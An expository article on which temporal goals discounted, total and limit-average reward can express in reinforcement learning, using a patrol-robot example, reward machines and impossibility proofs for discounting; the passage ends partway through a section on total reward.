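# Discounted, total and limit-average reward: which temporal goals each can express

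## Rewards, infinite behaviour and what it means to express a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to find the behaviour that makes its overall reward as large as possible. If the agent runs without end, its rewards form an infinite sequence, and defining the overall reward requires a rule that turns this sequence into a single value. Three common rules are a sum in which later rewards count for less, a plain sum, and the long-run average reward per step.

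People often have goals for a machine that are not expressed as numbers. For example, a lift should answer every call, and a reactor should never overheat. Such goals concern the whole of an infinite behaviour, and computer scientists who verify hardware and software have had a precise language for them for decades. Most learning algorithms accept only rewards, so a goal of this kind must be translated into rewards before an agent can be trained towards it. Whether a faithful translation exists depends on the goal, on how rewards are combined over time, and on what "faithful" means. The answer also bears on the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward.

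### Environment, policy, trace

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state s₀ and a table of probabilities P, where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

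Suppose a patrol robot has two states, a dock where it charges and a corridor. On the dock, it can stay or leave for the corridor. In the corridor, it can patrol, which keeps it there, or return to the dock. Every action is deterministic, and the robot starts on the dock. Its job is to keep coming back to the dock.

A labelling function L gives each state the basic facts that hold there. In the building example, the only fact needed is c for "charging", which is true on the dock and false in the corridor. The trace of a run is the infinite sequence of its labels. If the robot leaves the dock at once, patrols for one step, returns and then stays put, its trace is c, –, –, c, c, c and so on, where a dash means c is false.

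A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Some goals need memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The patrol robot would also need memory if it had to go out exactly once and then stay home. A memoryless policy that never leaves the dock fails, and one that leaves with positive probability either leaves again after each return or never settles at home. An MDP and a policy together fix a probability for every reasonable set of traces, so "the probability that the robot achieves its goal" is a definite number.

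### Three ways to add up an infinite stream

Write r₀, r₁, r₂, … for the rewards and E for the expected value over the traces that a policy produces. The three criteria are:

- Discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Total reward: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …].
- Limit-average reward: lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t].

The plain sum is the natural choice for a task that ends. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, calls it the common criterion for finite horizons and adds that the choice is less obvious for infinite horizons. An infinite sum can be infinite or, with rewards of both signs, undefined. Discounting avoids both problems when rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the discounted sum never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and rewards beyond some horizon hardly matter, which makes the criterion convenient for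 learning algorithms. The average came into use for processes that go on indefinitely, such as a production line, where there is no reason for earlier rewards to count more than later ones. Puterman, in *Markov Decision Processes*, treats the three criteria in separate chapters.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it begins on the dock and 0 for every other step. Three ways of behaving then give the following results.

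| Behaviour | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Total | Limit-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the dock | 10 | ∞ | 1 |
| On the dock at steps 0, 10, 20, … | 1.54 | ∞ | 0.1 |
| On the dock for two steps, then never again | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |

The third formula uses a limit inferior because the average may not converge. A robot with memory could spend 1 step on the dock, 2 in the corridor, 4 on the dock, 8 in the corridor, and so on, doubling each time. Its running average would keep oscillating between about 2/3 and 1/3, and the limit inferior is the lower of these values, 1/3. Memoryless policies in a finite MDP never cause this oscillation. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) considers only such policies, so it can use an ordinary limit.

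### Four kinds of goal

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines goals about infinite traces using a set Φ of good finite traces. The type of goal depends on how many of an infinite trace's prefixes, or finite beginnings, must lie in Φ. Reachability, which the paper calls "guarantee", requires at least one, safety requires all, recurrence requires infinitely many, and persistence requires all but finitely many.

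Linear temporal logic (LTL) has symbols for the same ideas. F p means that p holds eventually, at some step from now on, and G p means that p always holds. Combining them gives GF p, "always eventually", meaning that p holds infinitely often, and FG p, "eventually always". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, match three standard reinforcement learning tasks to these forms. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car to a hilltop is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is FG up.

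A third description uses finite automata. An automaton reads the trace one label at a time and moves among finitely many states of its own. It is deterministic if its current state and the label together determine its next state. A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on the whole run.

| Goal | Prefixes in Φ | LTL | The deterministic automaton accepts if its run | Patrol robot |
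|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | at least one | F p | enters an accepting state, which it then cannot leave | charges at least once |
| Safety | all | G p | never enters a rejecting state, which it could not leave | never stops charging |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | GF p | visits accepting states infinitely often (Büchi) | charges again and again |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG p | visits rejecting states only finitely often (co-Büchi) | parks on the dock for good in the end |

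An automaton with two states is enough for the robot's job, GF c. It is in state "on" if the last label contained c and in "off" if it did not. The Büchi condition is that a run visits "on" infinitely often. If the condition is instead that a run visits "off" only finitely often, the same automaton recognises FG c.

Recurrence and persistence are complements of each other. A trace fails to have infinitely many prefixes in Φ exactly if all but finitely many of its prefixes lie outside Φ, which is a persistence condition for the complement of Φ. In symbols, not-GF p is the same as FG not-p. The robot fails at its job exactly if from some step on it never charges again. Reachability and safety are complements for a similar reason, because "some prefix is good" fails exactly if all prefixes are bad.

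Every safety goal is also a recurrence goal, because all prefixes of a trace are good if and only if infinitely many of them have only good prefixes themselves. Every reachability goal is a recurrence goal too, because once a good prefix has occurred, every longer prefix contains it. Taking complements shows that both classes also lie inside persistence. These inclusions are strict. The patrol robot's goal GF c is a recurrence goal but not a safety goal, because any finite history can continue into a trace where the robot charges infinitely often, so no finite history shows that the goal has failed. It is not a reachability goal either, because any finite history can also continue with no more charging, so none shows that the goal has succeeded.

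Combining safety and reachability goals with "and", "or" and "not" gives what Manna and Pnueli call obligations, which are exactly the goals that are both recurrence and persistence. Combining recurrence and persistence goals in the same way gives the top class, reactivity. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula. As stated in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the finite-automaton version of this class contains all omega-regular objectives, which are the sets of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise. LTL can express most of these but not all. For example, "c holds at every even step, whatever happens at the odd ones" is omega-regular but has no LTL formula.

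A deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise recurrence goals but nothing above them. With Rabin acceptance, deterministic automata can recognise every omega-regular objective. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (A₁, R₁), …, (Aₙ, Rₙ) of sets of automaton states, and the automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, its run visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. "Charge again and again, and enter the kitchen only finitely often" needs one pair. Büchi acceptance is the case of a single pair with R₁ empty.

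Goals can also be described using a distance between traces, which is particularly helpful for discounting. Two traces are at distance 2⁻ʲ if they first differ at step j, so traces with a long common beginning are close. Manna and Pnueli show that the safety goals are then the closed sets, meaning that if a sequence of good traces converges, its limit is also good. Reachability goals are the open sets, recurrence goals are the countable intersections of open sets, and persistence goals are the countable unions of closed sets. The set of traces with endless charging is neither open nor closed. It is not closed because it contains traces that begin c, –, –, … and postpone the return to the dock for arbitrarily long, but does not contain their limit, in which the return never happens.

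### Rewards with a memory

The simplest rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the latest transition (s, a, s′). Two agents that make the same transition therefore get the same Markovian reward, even if their pasts differ. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018 to address this limitation, and describe them in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine is a finite automaton that follows the run and gives rewards according to its own state. It has a finite set U of machine states, a starting state u₀, a rule for the next machine state and a rule for the reward.

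The running example is an agent on a grid that should bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ once the agent has picked up coffee. If the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration in either state, the machine stops and gives no reward. Reaching the office therefore earns a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without, even though the grid square is the same.

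Ordinary algorithms can still learn from such a reward if they work on the product of the environment and the machine. The product's states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Action a takes (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if u′ is the machine's next state after that transition, and with probability 0 otherwise. "In the hallway with coffee" and "in the hallway without coffee" become two different states, and the reward is Markovian again on pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected discounted reward in the product as it does with the machine running alongside the environment. The learner doesn't need to know P, because it can act in the real environment and update u itself. For discounted reward, an optimal policy on the product can be memoryless, and *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) points out that such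 a policy becomes a finite-memory policy in the original MDP, with u as the memory.

The same construction works with a goal automaton in place of the reward machine. The probability that the trace satisfies the goal then equals the probability that the product's run meets the acceptance condition.

A reward machine with a single state is a Markovian reward. Larger machines still have finitely many states, so they cannot count without bound, and none can make the reward depend on exactly how many times the agent has visited a given place.

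A reward machine may in general read the environment's states and actions, which ties it to that environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines the abstract reward machine, which reads only labels. "Give reward 1 whenever c holds" is an abstract reward machine with one state, and it makes sense in any building that has a charger, whereas a reward for being in the third room on the left depends on a particular building's layout.

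### What "express" can mean

One could require a threshold such that a trace's value is above it if the trace satisfies the goal and below it if not. Discounted reward with "1 for each step on the dock" and γ = 0.9 fails this test. A robot that charges every tenth step forever satisfies the goal and earns 1.54, while a robot that charges twice and then never returns to the dock earns 1.9. Total reward passes because a trace earns infinite reward if and only if the robot charges infinitely often, so "infinite" serves as the threshold.

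Under the second meaning, a reward expresses a goal if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of achieving the goal. This reverses the results for the patrol robot, so discounted reward now expresses the goal and total reward does not. The only discounted-optimal behaviour is never to leave the dock, and a robot that never leaves is certain to charge infinitely often. For total reward, suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start and then either stays on the dock for ever or leaves for ever. Its expected total reward is half of infinity, which is still infinity, so no policy earns more. But it achieves the goal with probability only 1/2, although staying on the dock would achieve it with probability 1.

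This second meaning requires every optimal policy to achieve the goal, but it doesn't require every policy that achieves the goal to be optimal. A robot that goes out and comes back every ten steps also does its job perfectly, yet it earns less than the optimal discounted reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a stricter version, in which the reward must make every policy in a chosen acceptable set exactly optimal and every other policy worse. The paper considers only deterministic memoryless policies, of which the patrol robot has four. The only bad one is to leave and then patrol for ever. A reward of −1 for each patrol step and 0 for everything else meets the stricter requirement, because at γ = 0.9 the bad policy earns −9 and the other three earn 0.

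Under a third meaning, a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies by their probability of reaching the goal, with ties only where the probabilities are equal. Abel and colleagues motivate rankings with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. A designer may well care whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, and identifying the best policy does not settle that. Subramani and colleagues consider rankings useful because training often stops short of the optimum, and a reward that ranks all policies correctly is more likely to have pushed the agent in a good direction by then.

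By this standard, discounted reward fails even in the two-state building. Suppose one robot leaves the dock with probability 0.1 at each step and never returns. It earns 5.26, although it is certain to fail at its job. A second robot always leaves the dock at once and returns from the corridor with probability 0.1 at each step. This robot is certain to succeed but earns only 1.74.

A more complicated reward does not help. Consider robots that leave the dock at once and return with probability y at each step in the corridor. For every y above 0, the robot charges infinitely often with probability 1, so a reward that ranks policies correctly must give all these robots the same value. Discounted value depends almost entirely on the early steps, and over any fixed number of steps a robot with tiny y behaves almost exactly like one with y = 0. The value is therefore continuous in y, and the robot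 with y = 0 must have the same value as the others. But that robot never returns, so a correct ranking must put it strictly below them. No discounted Markovian reward, with any γ, can therefore rank all memoryless policies in this building by their probability of charging for ever, although a very simple reward gets the best policy right.

Ranking is a very strong requirement for a yes-or-no goal, because it means that a robot that charges often cannot get a higher reward than one that charges rarely. The second meaning is enough for someone who only wants a policy that works, and Alur and colleagues adopt it.

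### Which comes first, the reward or the environment

Those comparisons all kept the patrol robot's building the same. Abel and colleagues and Subramani and colleagues likewise fix the environment, including its probabilities, and then ask whether some reward suits it. In learning, however, the designer usually does not know the probabilities. Alur and colleagues therefore define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable rule that takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and goal, and returns a reward without using the transition function P. For every P on those states and actions, every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the goal. An abstract reward machine that works in every environment would be stronger still, because it depends only on the goal.

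The reward that produced the right policy in the first building fails in a second one, where the robot starts in a lobby and must commit to one of two wings. The near wing has a dock one step away, where the robot can stay for ever, but with probability 1/2 the robot falls down a stairwell instead and never gets out. The far wing is a safe circuit that passes a dock every ten steps. The robot achieves the goal GF c with probability 1 in the far wing and 1/2 in the near wing. With the same reward of 1 per step on a dock and γ = 0.9, however, the expected discounted reward is 4.5 in the near wing and 0.54 in the far wing. The optimal policy for this reward therefore chooses the near wing and fails the goal half the time.

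A designer who knows the floor plan can do better by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent in the stairwell and 0 for every other step. The near wing then earns −4.5 and the far wing 0, so the robot correctly chooses the far wing. But if the far wing's floor is slippery, so that every step there, including the first, carries a 1% chance of the same fall, the right choice changes, even though only P is different. The robot now ends in the stairwell with probability 1 if it chooses the far wing, and with probability 0.5 if it chooses the near wing. The far wing still earns more, −0.83 against −4.5, because falls there tend to come late and discounting shrinks their penalty. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the near wing's return higher on this floor (about −500 against −909), but if the chance of a fall were 0.05% per step, the far wing would again earn more (about −333 against −500) and the robot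 would choose wrongly. Someone who knew the new probabilities could write a third reward that works, for instance 1 per step on the near dock.

Alur and colleagues proved that no abstract reward machine, which reads only labels, gives the right optimal policies for GF b ("b holds infinitely often") in every MDP under limit-average reward. They left open whether a rule could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* gives such a rule for all omega-regular objectives. The two theorems do not conflict, because the machines in the second read the environment's states and actions as well as the labels.

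## Why discounted reward cannot capture "ever", "always" or "again and again"

A discounted sum stays finite because late rewards contribute almost nothing to it, but this also limits which goals it can express. These limits appear even for single traces, without probabilities. We allow the reward at step t to be any function of the labels up to step t, with values between 0 and 1. This covers every abstract reward machine, because shifting and rescaling its rewards doesn't change which of two traces earns more. It also covers rewards with unlimited memory. V(w) denotes the discounted sum that a trace w earns.

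### Late steps hardly count

The rewards in a trace from step t onwards add up to at most γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ). Two traces with the same first t labels have the same first t rewards, so their values differ by at most this amount. With γ = 0.9, a trace can have a value of up to 10, but the values of two traces that agree for the first 50 steps differ by at most about 0.05, and the values of two that agree for the first 100 steps differ by less than 0.0003.

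This makes V continuous with respect to the distance between traces, so traces that are close together have values that are close together. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) defines discounting by this property: a function on traces is discounting if for every ε > 0 there is an n such that any two traces with the same first n labels have values less than ε apart. The definition does not require powers of γ. If the reward at step t had the weight 1/(t + 1)² instead of γᵗ, the tail would still shrink to zero, and the arguments below about single traces would still hold. Using a different discount curve therefore does not remove this limitation, as long as the curve's weights have a finite sum.

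### What a threshold can define

Suppose a goal consists of exactly those traces w with V(w) ≥ v, for some threshold v. Boker and colleagues imagine a monitor that watches a trace step by step and tracks which values are still possible. For a discounted sum, the possible values after t steps lie between the sum so far and the sum so far plus γᵗ/(1 − γ). This range shrinks towards a single point, so if the trace's value is below v, the whole range eventually lies below v and no continuation can reach the threshold. The monitor can therefore detect every failure after finitely many steps, which makes the goal a safety goal, or in topological terms a closed set.

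With a strict threshold, V(w) > v, the same argument applies to success. If the value is above v, the range of values still possible eventually lies entirely above v, so some finite beginning of the trace guarantees success. The goal is therefore a reachability goal, or an open set. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) states that, for every discount factor and every rational threshold, the relations ≥, ≤ and = give safety goals, and >, < and ≠ give their complements. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) had already proved this for the threshold 0.

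Conversely, every safety goal and every reachability goal can be written as a threshold on a discounted sum. For a safety goal, the reward is −1 at the first step where failure is certain and 0 at every other step. A trace that fails at step k is worth −γᵏ and a trace that never fails is worth 0, so the goal is V(w) ≥ 0. For a reachability goal, the reward is 1 at the first step where success is certain and 0 at every other step. A trace that succeeds at step k is worth γᵏ and a trace that never succeeds is worth 0, so the goal is V(w) > 0. If rewards can depend on the past, thresholds on a discounted sum therefore define exactly the safety goals and the reachability goals.

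Some of these goals are odd. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step on which it charges, with γ = 1/2 and the threshold V(w) ≥ 1. It meets the threshold if it charges at step 0 or at every later step. A small automaton can check this by tracking how much the robot still has to earn, in units of the current step's weight. This amount starts at 1, and after each step the automaton subtracts the reward and doubles the result. Success is certain once the amount is 0 or less. Failure is certain once it exceeds 2, because all future rewards together are worth at most 2 in these units. Only the amounts 1 and 2 leave the outcome open, so the automaton needs only a few states.

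With γ = 0.9, the automaton would have to divide by 0.9 instead of doubling, and the amount could take infinitely many values between 0 and 10. Bansal and colleagues show that, for whole-number rewards, a finite automaton can do the comparison if and only if 1/γ is a whole number, which rules out usual choices such as 0.9 and 0.99. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010), in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, prove that the goal V(w) ≥ 1 for this same reward is not omega-regular when γ is a rational number between 1/2 and 1. Their proof constructs a trace whose value is exactly 1, although each of its finite beginnings could be continued to a value on either side of the threshold. Whether a given set of rewards can hit a given value exactly is a separate problem, and *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) solves a version of it with randomness.

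### Repetition and settling down

Thresholds can thus define some goals that no finite automaton can recognise, but they cannot define "infinitely often c" or "eventually always c". Call a step good if c holds and bad if it doesn't, and consider two families of traces:

- k bad steps, followed by good steps for ever
- k good steps, followed by bad steps for ever

Every trace in the top family satisfies both the recurrence goal GF c and the persistence goal FG c. As k grows, these traces converge to the trace with only bad steps, which satisfies neither. If either goal had the form V(w) ≥ v, every trace in the family would have value at least v, and so would the all-bad trace, because V is continuous. But the all-bad trace fails both goals, so neither goal has this form.

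Every trace in the bottom family fails both goals, but as k grows these traces converge to the all-good trace, which satisfies both. If either goal had the form V(w) > v, every trace in the family would have value at most v, and so, in the limit, would the all-good trace, even though it satisfies the goal. So neither kind of threshold works, for any reward and any discount factor. This is because no finite beginning decides whether GF c or FG c holds, whereas a discounted value depends almost entirely on a finite beginning.

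*Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee et al.) uses the same two families of traces to prove that no discounted-sum automaton can put a gap between the values of traces that satisfy such a goal and the values of those that don't. The result also covers nondeterministic automata, which may have several runs on one trace and assign it the value of the best run.

A natural reward for persistence can rank traces in the wrong order. Let γ = 0.99 and give a reward of 0.01 for each good step, so that a trace with only good steps is worth 1. A trace with 69 good steps followed by only bad steps is worth 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or 0.5002. A trace with 69 bad steps followed by good steps forever is worth 0.99⁶⁹, or 0.4998. The first trace fails the goal but scores higher than the second, which satisfies it. A larger discount factor only increases the number of initial steps needed to produce this wrong ranking,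 as the following table shows for a reward of 1 − γ per good step.

| γ | k | k good steps, then none | k bad steps, then good for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.5217 | 0.4783 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.5001 | 0.4999 |

This problem extends from traces to policies, even in deterministic environments. Suppose an abstract reward machine, with any discount factor γ, gives more reward when all steps after the start are good than when they are all bad. It then fails in an environment where the agent chooses at the start between two corridors, one with k good steps followed by bad steps forever, and the other with k bad steps followed by good steps forever. If k is large enough, the corridors' values are close to those of the all-good and all-bad traces respectively, so the corridor that violates the goal has the higher value. If the machine doesn't give the all-good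 trace more reward than the all-bad one, it fails in an environment where the agent chooses directly between those two traces. Therefore, no abstract reward machine with discounting can capture GF c or FG c in every environment.

Several discounted rewards can't express GF c either, even if each has its own γ and threshold and the conditions are combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each condition is a safety or reachability goal, so the combination is an obligation. Every obligation is a persistence goal, which GF c is not. If it were, there would be a set Φ of finite traces such that a trace satisfies GF c exactly when all but finitely many of its prefixes lie in Φ. We could then build a trace by taking bad steps until a prefix falls outside Φ, which must happen because bad steps for ever would fail GF c. We add one good step, return to bad steps until another prefix falls outside Φ, and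 repeat. The resulting trace has infinitely many good steps, so it satisfies GF c, but infinitely many of its prefixes lie outside Φ, which is a contradiction.

Discounted reward fails to capture these goals even when the value retains all the information about late steps. With γ = 1/3 and a reward of 1 per good step, any two different traces have different values, because at the first step t where they differ, one trace gains 3⁻ᵗ and the other can recover at most half of that later. The value therefore determines the whole trace, including whether good steps occur infinitely often. But the traces that satisfy the goal and those that fail it are so interleaved along the number line that preferring higher values cannot separate them.

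### Why chance breaks reaching and avoiding as well

Reachability and safety do have thresholds that separate the traces that satisfy the goal from those that don't, and in a deterministic environment this is enough to ensure that optimal policies satisfy the goal when it is achievable. For example, if the agent receives a reward of 1 on its first visit to a target and no other reward, a trace that first reaches the target at step k has a return of γᵏ, and a trace that never reaches it has a return of 0. An optimal policy will therefore reach the target if it can, even if the target is far away.

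When outcomes are random, the agent maximises an average over many traces, so it matters how far above the threshold each successful trace lies. For the expected reward to equal the probability of success, every successful trace must be worth 1 and every other trace 0. *Quantitative Languages* proves that no discounted-sum automaton can assign these values for reachability. As k grows, traces that first succeed at step k converge to a trace that never succeeds, so their values must approach the value of failure. Early success is therefore worth much more than late success, although both satisfy the goal equally.

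Suppose an agent can take a risky route, which reaches the target in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, or a sure route, which always reaches it in ten steps. The sure route is better for the goal "reach the target at some point". The expected discounted reward is 0.9γ for the risky route and γ¹⁰ for the sure one, so the sure route has the higher reward only if γ⁹ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.988. If the sure route takes a hundred steps, γ must exceed about 0.999. With γ fixed at 0.99, the risky route has the higher reward once the sure route takes twelve or more steps (0.891 against 0.886 at twelve).

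A smaller risk requires a larger γ. If the risky route succeeds with probability 0.99, the sure ten-step route has the higher discounted value only when γ is above about 0.9989. In general, if the risky route succeeds with probability q and the sure route takes n steps, γ must exceed the (n − 1)-th root of q. This bound approaches 1 as n grows or as q approaches 1, so no single γ is large enough for all environments. If the environment is known, one can choose a γ that is large enough for it.

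Common learning algorithms work with these values. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists Q-learning and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning among the methods that credit a first visit at step k with γᵏ. The paper regards reachability as the core problem underlying all omega-regular goals, so a failure on reachability is more serious than a failure on an unusual formula.

For safety goals the problem is reversed, and an agent can prefer a certain late accident to a possible early one, as on the slippery floor of the far wing. If the first accident gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, a certain accident at step 231 is worth about −0.098. That is slightly better than the −0.099 for a 10% chance of an accident at step 1 and no accident ever otherwise.

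### Alur and colleagues' four-state proof

The problem extends beyond the particular rewards in these examples. Alur and colleagues prove that there is a fixed set of states, actions and labels for which no discounted reward machine gives the right optimal policies for reachability under all transition probabilities. This holds for every γ, even if the reward machine can read the environment's states and actions as well as its labels.

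Their environment has four states and a single real decision, which the agent makes at the start:

- In the starting state s₀, action a₁ leads to the target s₁ with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end s₃.
- In s₀, action a₂ leads to a waiting room s₂.
- In s₂, the agent stays for another step with probability p₃ and otherwise moves to the target.
- The agent never leaves s₁ or s₃.

The proof works like a game. The designer first commits to a discount factor γ and a reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1. The opponent then picks the probabilities as follows.

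1. **Find the gap ε.** Set p₁ = p₃ = 1 for the moment. Action a₁ now certainly reaches the target, and action a₂ leaves the agent in the waiting room for ever. Since the reward must work for these probabilities too, the run through a₁ must earn more than the run through a₂, by some amount ε > 0.
2. **Choose t.** Pick t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. All rewards after the first t steps together can then make up at most half of the gap.
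3. **Choose p₃.** Lower p₃ very slightly below 1, so that the chance of leaving the waiting room within t steps is at most (1 − γ)ε/8. Since no run can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), these early departures add at most ε/8 to the expected reward of a₂.
4. **Choose p₁.** Lower p₁ below 1 as well, but by so little that a₁ still earns at least ε/4 more than the upper bound for a run that stays in the waiting room for t steps.

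Action a₁ still has the higher expected reward, by at least ε/8. But an agent in the waiting room now eventually leaves with probability 1, so a₂ is certain to reach the target, while a₁ reaches it only with probability p₁ < 1. The optimal policy for the reward therefore chooses a₁, even though a₂ is now the right choice for the goal.

Suppose the designer proposes γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on the first visit to the target. Without randomness, a₁ is worth 0.9 and a₂ is worth 0, so ε = 0.9. The opponent can choose t = 30, p₃ = 0.9997 and p₁ = 0.75. Action a₁ then earns 0.675 and reaches the target three times out of four. Action a₂ reaches it every time but takes more than 3,000 steps on average, so it earns 0.0024.

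The designer must choose γ and the rewards before the opponent chooses the probabilities, because the opponent needs γ and the rewards to find ε and t, and needs t to choose p₃. If the opponent chose first, the designer could see which action is better and reward that one.

The same four states also give a counterexample for safety. Let s₁ be the state to avoid, and let p₁ = p₃ = 1 at first. Action a₁ then certainly fails and a₂ certainly stays safe, so a correct reward must make a₂ worth more. If p₃ and p₁ are slightly lower, as before, the agent in the waiting room eventually enters s₁ with probability 1, while a₁ avoids it with the small probability 1 − p₁. The right choice is now a₁, but the expected rewards barely change, so a₂ still earns more.

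The argument does not depend on the reward machine having finitely many states. Alur and colleagues point out that it applies to any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole history. More memory cannot help, because the two actions differ in the wrong direction only after step t. With perfect memory, a reward can depend on whether the agent first reached the target after 3,000 steps, but any reward given then is multiplied by γ³⁰⁰⁰.

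Rewards without an upper limit would help. If the first visit to the target at step k earned γ⁻ᵏ, its discounted value would be 1 for every k, and the expected discounted reward would equal the probability of reaching the target. But such a reward only cancels the discounting, and a reward machine can't produce it, because finitely many machine states and transitions allow only finitely many different rewards.

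Alur and colleagues show that a weaker requirement also cannot be met for reachability and safety, namely that policies close to optimal for the reward be close to optimal for the goal. This holds even if the designer may alter the MDP, as long as the learner can still simulate the altered version without knowing the transition probabilities.

### What discounting does express

Discounted reward can express goals with a deadline, such as "charge within the first ten steps" or "don't overheat during the first thousand steps", because their outcome is certain after a known number of steps n. A reward machine can count to n while following the goal's automaton, then give a reward of 1 at step n if the trace has succeeded. All other rewards are 0. The expected discounted reward of any policy is then γⁿ times its probability of success.

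Since γⁿ is the same for all policies, this reward meets even the strict standard of ranking every policy by its probability of achieving the goal. An abstract reward machine can give this reward, which works for every γ between 0 and 1 in every environment.

If there are finitely many labels, a goal whose outcome always becomes certain after finitely many steps has a fixed deadline by which this happens. Suppose instead that for every n, some beginning of length n left the outcome open. Every shorter beginning of it would leave the outcome open too, so the open beginnings would form an infinite tree in which each one has only finitely many continuations by one label. By König's lemma, this tree would contain an infinite path, which would be a trace whose outcome never becomes certain, contradicting the assumption. In topological terms, the goals with a fixed deadline are the sets of traces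 that are both open and closed.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove a converse for thresholds. If no trace has a value within some distance of the threshold, then a fixed number of steps determines which side of it a trace falls on. This is again because later rewards add little to the value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 0.01, traces that agree for 230 steps differ in value by less than 0.1. If every successful trace is worth at least 0.1 more than every failing one, the first 230 steps must therefore decide the outcome. So a discounted reward can separate success from failure by a clear margin only if the goal is always decided by a fixed deadline.

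Continuity helps learning because a finite run determines almost the whole value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that uniformly continuous objectives allow sampling guarantees.

A designer can therefore replace "reach the target at some point" with "reach the target within n steps" and express the new goal exactly, but n is hard to choose. In the four-state environment with p₁ = 0.75 and p₃ = 0.9997, the waiting room leads to the target within 1,000 steps only about 26% of the time, so a₁ is the better action for that deadline. The waiting room is better only for deadlines beyond about 4,600 steps, and that threshold depends on probabilities the designer doesn't know.

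## Total reward: exact for reaching and avoiding, empty for repetition

Without a discount, a reward at step 3,000 counts as much as a reward at step 1, so a designer who wants an agent to "reach the target at some point" no longer needs a deadline. An abstract reward machine with two states is enough: it starts in "not yet" and moves to "done" the first time the target's label holds. That move gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The total is therefore 1 for a trace that reaches the target and 0 for any other trace, so the expected total reward is exactly the probability of reaching the target.

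For safety, the machine gives −1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. The expected total is the negative of the probability of a violation, which equals the probability of staying safe minus 1.

Neither argument depends on the transition probabilities, so both equalities hold in every environment and for every policy, including policies with memory. The rewards therefore rank all policies correctly. In the four-state environment where discounting failed, with p₁ = 0.75 and p₃ = 0.9997, action a₁ now has an expected total reward of 0.75 and the waiting room has 1. If the patrol robot's goal is to stay out of the stairwell, the expected total reward is −0.5 for the near wing and −1 for the slippery far wing, whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 0.05% per step.

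The machine needs its single bit of memory unless the run ends when it reaches the target. Without the bit, a reward of 1 for every step on the target counts visits, so a route that passes the target three times with probability 1/2 and otherwise misses it has an expected reward of 1.5, higher than the 1 for a route that is certain to pass it once.

The same method works for obligations, which combine reaching and avoiding. For "visit the lab and never enter the kitchen", the machine gives 1 on the first visit to the lab if the robot has not yet entered the kitchen, and −1 if it later enters the kitchen. The total is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A suitable automaton for an obligation switches between accepting and rejecting states only a bounded number of times. Giving 1 for each switch to accepting and −1 for each switch back makes the expected total equal the probability of success,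 up to a constant if the automaton starts in an accepting state.

### When the sum exists

If a robot earns 1 on the dock and −1 in the corridor, and alternates between them, its running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, without ever settling. In general, one can define the total as the expected sum of the positive rewards minus the expected sum of the absolute values of the negative rewards. This difference is defined unless both expected sums are infinite.

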